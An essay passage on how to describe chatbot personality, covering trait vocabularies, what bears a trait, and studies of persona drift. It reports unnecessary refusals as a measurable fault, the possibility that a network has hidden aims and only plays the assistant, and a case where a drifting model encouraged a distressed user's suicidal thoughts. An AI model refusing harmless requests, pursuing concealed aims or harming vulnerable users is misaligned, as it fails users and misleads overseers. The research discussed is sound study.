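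The same study also shows why a list of choices isn't enough to describe character. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with the axis built from reasons, its answer was to leave the groceries in their bags, and the reason given was that this felt spontaneous and flexible. With an axis built from the written actions, the choice was the same, but the reason given was not being in the mood to unpack. A count of choices would treat these answers as identical, although most people would call only the second lazy.

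### Human words and machine words

Each vocabulary has different strengths, and the better choice depends on what somebody wants to know.

| | Human vocabulary | Machine vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Scores from large human samples already exist | No human scores, and many statements make little sense for people |
| Familiarity to users | Users already call assistants "friendly" or "polite" | Some terms are clear, but others need explaining |
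| Conduct specific to machines | Little about refusals, disclaimers or malfunctions | Covers them directly |
| Durability | The words have remained useful for decades | The factors may change with each generation of models |

A clinic that wants to know whether its chatbot seems colder than its receptionists needs words that apply to both. The Big Five and the circumplex provide them, and observers can rate conversations with the chatbot and the receptionists on the same scale. Existing human scores are less useful than they appear, because a chatbot's self-report can be compared with them only if an answer means the same thing for people and machines.

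Users also naturally describe assistants in human words. In laboratory sessions run by Völkel and colleagues, 90 percent of participants called at least one assistant "helpful" and 67 percent called one "friendly". The machine terms vary in clarity. In Contreras's study, the three judges' ratings correlated on average at 0.83 for guardedness but 0.32 for deference. A model that follows an instruction it could have questioned might seem deferential to one rater and competent to another.

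Traits drawn from machine behaviour are clearly better for describing things that people rarely do. The circumplex can describe whether a refusal sounds kind or curt, but not how often a model refuses. An agreeableness score is of little use to a developer trying to reduce unnecessary refusals, because it might stay the same while the refusals doubled. Guardedness describes the problem directly, and people and judges can both see it in the replies, even if the model's own description of it is unhelpful.

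The machine vocabulary may not last as well as the human one. If every developer fixed unnecessary refusals, models would no longer differ in them, and guardedness would drop out of the next factor analysis. The verbosity factor already depends heavily on one company's models. Human trait factors face a similar problem when post-training makes models alike, but the words keep their meaning for people.

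Keeping the measurements separate from the factors would help. Researchers could record simple quantities, such as the share of harmless requests a model refuses, and have people rate the same replies for warmth and dominance. They could then derive factors from some developers' models and test them on other developers' models. Contreras estimates that researchers would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation as large as the one for verbosity. If the factors changed a few years later, researchers could still compare the refusal rates of old and new models.

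## What does it assume to give a chatbot human traits?

A clinic that calls its appointment chatbot "agreeable" may mean only that the chatbot's messages sound kind, or it may mean that something inside the network makes the chatbot treat patients well. The second claim assumes much more, and evidence that the messages sound kind does little to support it.

### Four meanings of "this model is agreeable"

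Suppose a patient writes to complain that the clinic has cancelled an appointment. The chatbot apologises and offers two new times, and a manager calls the model agreeable. This could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Evidence it requires | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates itself as agreeable | Consistent answers to a questionnaire with balanced keys | Studying how models describe themselves |
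| Its text reads as agreeable | Ratings of many messages by several people who agree with one another | Choosing a tone, or comparing the chatbot with receptionists |
| It behaves agreeably across tasks | Its conduct in many tasks and separate conversations, including difficult ones | Predicting what it will do in a new setting |
| An internal state makes it behave agreeably | Experiments that change the state and so change behaviour, and signs that the state is active in ordinary use | Explaining its conduct, or correcting it inside the network |

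The four do not always occur together. A chatbot could give itself the highest rating for consideration and then write curtly, or write a kind message and still refuse to offer another appointment. It could also be kind and flexible with every patient because the clinic's prompt contains a rule about rebooking and a list of polite phrases. In that case, a researcher who searched the network for a general trait of agreeableness might not find one.

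Psychologists conflate similar claims about people. In *Personality ≠ Big Five traits ≠ Self-reports*, Rauthmann objects to the sentence "We assessed personality with the Big Five" because personality, the five traits and people's ratings of themselves are three different things.

### What has the trait?

Describing a chatbot with human traits assumes that there is something the traits belong to. The trained network is an awkward candidate because it can produce both a gentle therapist and a ruthless investor. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the network to an author. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm one. It makes sense to call David disloyal, but not the network that wrote him. On their account, the default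 assistant is also a character, refined by post-training, and words like "agreeable" describe that character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the assistant character explains. The network might be a neutral simulator that only works out what the assistant would do, or it might have aims of its own and play the assistant to serve them. In the second case, a description of the assistant could be accurate for years and then fail when the network's aims conflict with the assistant's.

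The default assistant seems to have a definite character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed most along a direction running from characters such as a bard or a ghost to ones such as a reviewer or a consultant. The default assistant was 3 percent of the range from the consultant end. On the next nine directions it was somewhere in the middle. The assistant also differed a little between models. The traits closest to Gemma's included "calm" and "methodical", while those closest to Llama's included "patient" and "diplomatic".

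Some philosophers think the best candidate is smaller still. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion is an illusion, because each reply is processed separately and successive replies may come from data centres in different cities. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They think it arises between the user and the model, and that it is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the efficient way to predict the conversation. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because nobody needs to attribute beliefs to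 Wilson to predict what the ball will do. Keeling and Street claim only that their view is plausible, because it relies on a contested theory of what it is to have a mind.

Researchers can describe a chatbot's traits without settling this dispute. If two data centres run copies of the same network on the same transcript, their next replies will be about equally warm. Differences between models matter more. If the service sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, the chatbot as a whole has a steady manner only if both models share it.

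What a trait should be attributed to depends on how the description will be used. A game designer cares about a persona, a customer choosing between products cares about the default assistant, and a patient with a complaint cares about one conversation. Much of the questionnaire evidence comes from varying the persona, so it is most useful to the game designer.

### Does a trait cause behaviour or summarise it?

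Saying that a chatbot apologised because it is agreeable is circular if the only reason for calling it agreeable is that it often apologises. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* makes this objection to explaining people's behaviour with the Big Five, because psychologists form the broad traits by aggregating that same behaviour. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, by contrast, defend traits as real tendencies that help explain what people do.

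Critics of the causal view can still use traits as summaries. If a chatbot has been polite a thousand times, a clinic can expect more polite messages without knowing why the chatbot is polite. But a summary doesn't show when the pattern will break. The clinic would have a better chance of predicting that if it knew what caused the politeness.

*Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* argues that a trait need not be either a material cause of behaviour or a mere summary of it, because a trait can explain behaviour by way of a person's reasons. This suits everyday talk about people, but for a chatbot it again raises the question of what has the reasons. Keeling and Street would allow a character in a conversation to have them, whereas on Birch's view there is no lasting character to do so.

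The causal view is easier to test on a language model than on a person, because researchers can change the model's activations and rerun the same conversation. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, which is a causal claim. However, a pattern that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily what normally causes it.

Lu and colleagues came closer to testing what normally causes the behaviour. They changed the models' activations only when these left the default assistant's usual range, pushing them back towards it. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. Because the method acts only on departures that arise during the conversation, those departures probably contribute to the bad replies. However, the experiment concerns how closely a model keeps to its default character, so agreeableness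 would need a separate experiment.

### How steady must behaviour be?

People with stable traits don't behave the same way all the time. Whole trait theory, which tries to reconcile traits with the influence of situations, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. As *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* explains, the distribution has both an average and a spread. The spread is wide. Research described in *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* suggests that everyone eventually shows the whole range of states. A simple version of the idea is

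behaviour now = usual level + effect of the situation + remainder

Nearly everyone is quieter at a funeral, but a talkative person may still say more than the other mourners. The fair test of a chatbot's traits is therefore whether it differs from other chatbots in the same direction across situations, even if the situation changes how all of them behave.

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents the same trait prompts in four settings: small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision and comforting someone. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low, and the partner was always an agent without a persona. In the joint decision, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a museum fire. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in agreement.

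| Trait in the prompt | Refund dispute: high, low | Museum fire: high, low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0, 0 | 90, 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 10, 0 | 50, 60 |
| Extraversion | 10, 20 | 80, 40 |
| Agreeableness | 20, 0 | 90, 70 |
| Neuroticism | 0, 10 | 90, 30 |

Only agreeableness had an effect in the same direction in both settings. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so a 10-point gap may come from a single conversation.

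The concessions support the result for agreeableness. Agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 percent of the refund by the end of the dispute, while disagreeable buyers had given up less than 10 percent for most of it. In the museum task, agreeable agents moved about 6 or 7 points from their first ranking, and disagreeable agents moved less than 3. Adopting the partner's ranking outright would have meant moving 12 points.

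Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the differences between settings as the kind of adaptation that whole trait theory describes. They may be right, but the study had no human comparison, and almost any result could fit the theory. For example, the anxious agents gave way to a colleague and held firm against a shop. An anxious person might do the same, but the opposite pattern would have seemed just as natural.

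Two of the study's three measures of language also gave different results for how much the agents adapted. A model's ratings of the agents' personality showed clearer differences between high and low prompts in small talk and the museum task than in the other settings. But the agents' word use hardly changed across settings. For example, positive emotion words made up about 10 percent of an agreeable agent's words in every setting, including the angry dispute. The rating model had information about which setting it was judging, so some of the apparent adaptation may have come from its assumptions about how people behave there.

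### Drift in long conversations

A prompt that sets a chatbot's character comes at the start of a conversation, and everything said afterwards can also change how the chatbot behaves. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one suspected cause is that the original prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

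In another early study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. Nine models completed 14 questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. Llama 3.1 8B's scores showed no significant change on 23 of the questionnaires' 40 scales, compared with only 7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models more readily invented memories and feelings, which became part of the conversation and may have shaped later answers. Small models more often replied that they were an AI.

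Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more, but this depends on what one counts. Of the 12 personality scales, both sizes of Qwen 2 kept 11 stable, both sizes of Mixtral kept 7, and GPT-4o kept none. Counting significant changes also doesn't show how large they were. Assigning a persona helped the largest Llama model but made little difference to GPT-4o.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied much longer exchanges, using 57 real programming sessions. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded it, so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length:

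drift = score after filler − score after the real session

One model said it had no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language after the filler, but chose Python after the real session. Of 23 models compared on one session, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. The shift usually appeared early and didn't keep growing. Later tests found a drift of 1.20 points in Anthropic's Opus 5 and almost none in OpenAI's GPT-6.

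The size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but when the researchers used five judges, the judges disagreed even about its direction. They agreed more on which models drifted more, so a model's tendency to drift may be more stable than the manner it drifts from. The comparison of 23 models is also weakened because all of them read a session that Claude had written, and some may simply have picked up its style.

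Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that programming kept models close to their default character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues examined activations during the work, while Ding and colleagues examined answers to a personal question asked in the middle of it. Ding and colleagues don't assume that an inner persona has changed, and changing activations along the one direction they tried did not reproduce their behavioural scores. Their evidence is about how the text reads, which is the second of the four meanings.

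### Six requirements for a personality

In their March 2026 position paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues list six characteristics that psychologists commonly require of personality traits and conclude that language models do not fully meet any of them.

| Characteristic | Their verdict | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors | Mixed findings, and many researchers reject the idea | Unstable answers to a questionnaire can't rule out an internal factor |
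| They are stable over time | Too little evidence to support it | A gap in the research is not a failed test |
| They are consistent over situations | Very little evidence, because scores change with prompts, personas and partners | Telling a model to play someone else is an odd kind of situation |
| They capture differences between individuals | Limited support, because most models have a similar, socially desirable profile | Models could resemble one another and still differ from people |
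| They influence and predict behaviour | Mixed findings | Human traits also predict single actions weakly |
| They summarise behaviour usefully | Rejected in theory and in practice | Unsuitable questionnaire items don't discredit ordinary adjectives |

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models meet none of the six "fully", but their evidence is stronger for some than for others. On stability over time, they mostly found that researchers hadn't reported the right statistics. They had firmer evidence on differences between individuals, since most of the studies they cite found much the same pattern in different models.

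Stability over time also means something different for a model. People keep their traits even though their bodies and circumstances change, whereas a network with fixed weights cannot change as it ages. If its answers differ a month later, the cause must be random sampling, a different prompt or an update released under the same name. Researchers who retest a chatbot therefore need to know which version they are testing.

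Whether a model meets the third requirement depends on whether the personality is attributed to the network or to the default assistant. Zierahn and colleagues cite many studies in which a model's scores changed because researchers had assigned it a personality. These changes are good evidence against a fixed personality in the network but poor evidence against one in the default assistant, much as an actor's success as a villain is poor evidence about how the actor treats friends. Zierahn and colleagues also cite changes caused by small differences in wording, which are stronger evidence against a fixed personality in the default assistant.

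Their argument is strongest against the claim that a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person. It is weaker against more modest uses of questionnaires, some of which Zierahn and colleagues accept. They think personality tests might provide a standard vocabulary for how a chatbot treats people, if researchers check what the scores measure. They also think models may have stable traits of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions.

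### Synthetic personality and its limits

Serapio-García and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to have found a human personality. They call what they measure "synthetic" personality and describe it as traits that people may perceive in a model's output. This defence is reasonable, because a reader can call a chatbot's message warm in the same way as a letter, without knowing who wrote it or whether the writer meant it. The description holds if readers agree on it, whether or not the model has an inner life.

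But some of the uses they propose need more than a description of text. They suggest their method could be used before a model's release to predict toxic behaviour across a broad range of tasks. That is a claim of the third kind, and their only evidence from outside the questionnaires is social media posts, each written in a single turn. They acknowledge that this gives only a partial picture and call for tests over several turns of dialogue. They also describe traits in models as "latent", a word that many readers will take to mean a hidden cause.

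A claim about a chatbot's traits can become broader as it passes from one reader to the next. A developer might report a high agreeableness score, a brochure might then call the assistant agreeable, and a regulator reviewing it for a mental health service might assume that it will stay kind in a crisis. In one test by Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from its default character while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A questionnaire given in fresh conversations could not have revealed this change.

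Users can make a similar mistake when they take kind wording as a sign that the chatbot cares about them. Birch expects millions of people to attribute human-like minds to chatbots because chatbots mimic people and play roles. Even Keeling and Street, who think a character in a conversation may have beliefs and desires, take no position on whether it is conscious.

Developers could prevent much of the confusion by stating what has the trait and how they tested it. "Our assistant is agreeable" could mean many things. A regulator can check a more specific claim, such as "In 200 long conversations with distressed users, this version stayed courteous in 190, according to three human raters", and can ask about the other ten conversations.
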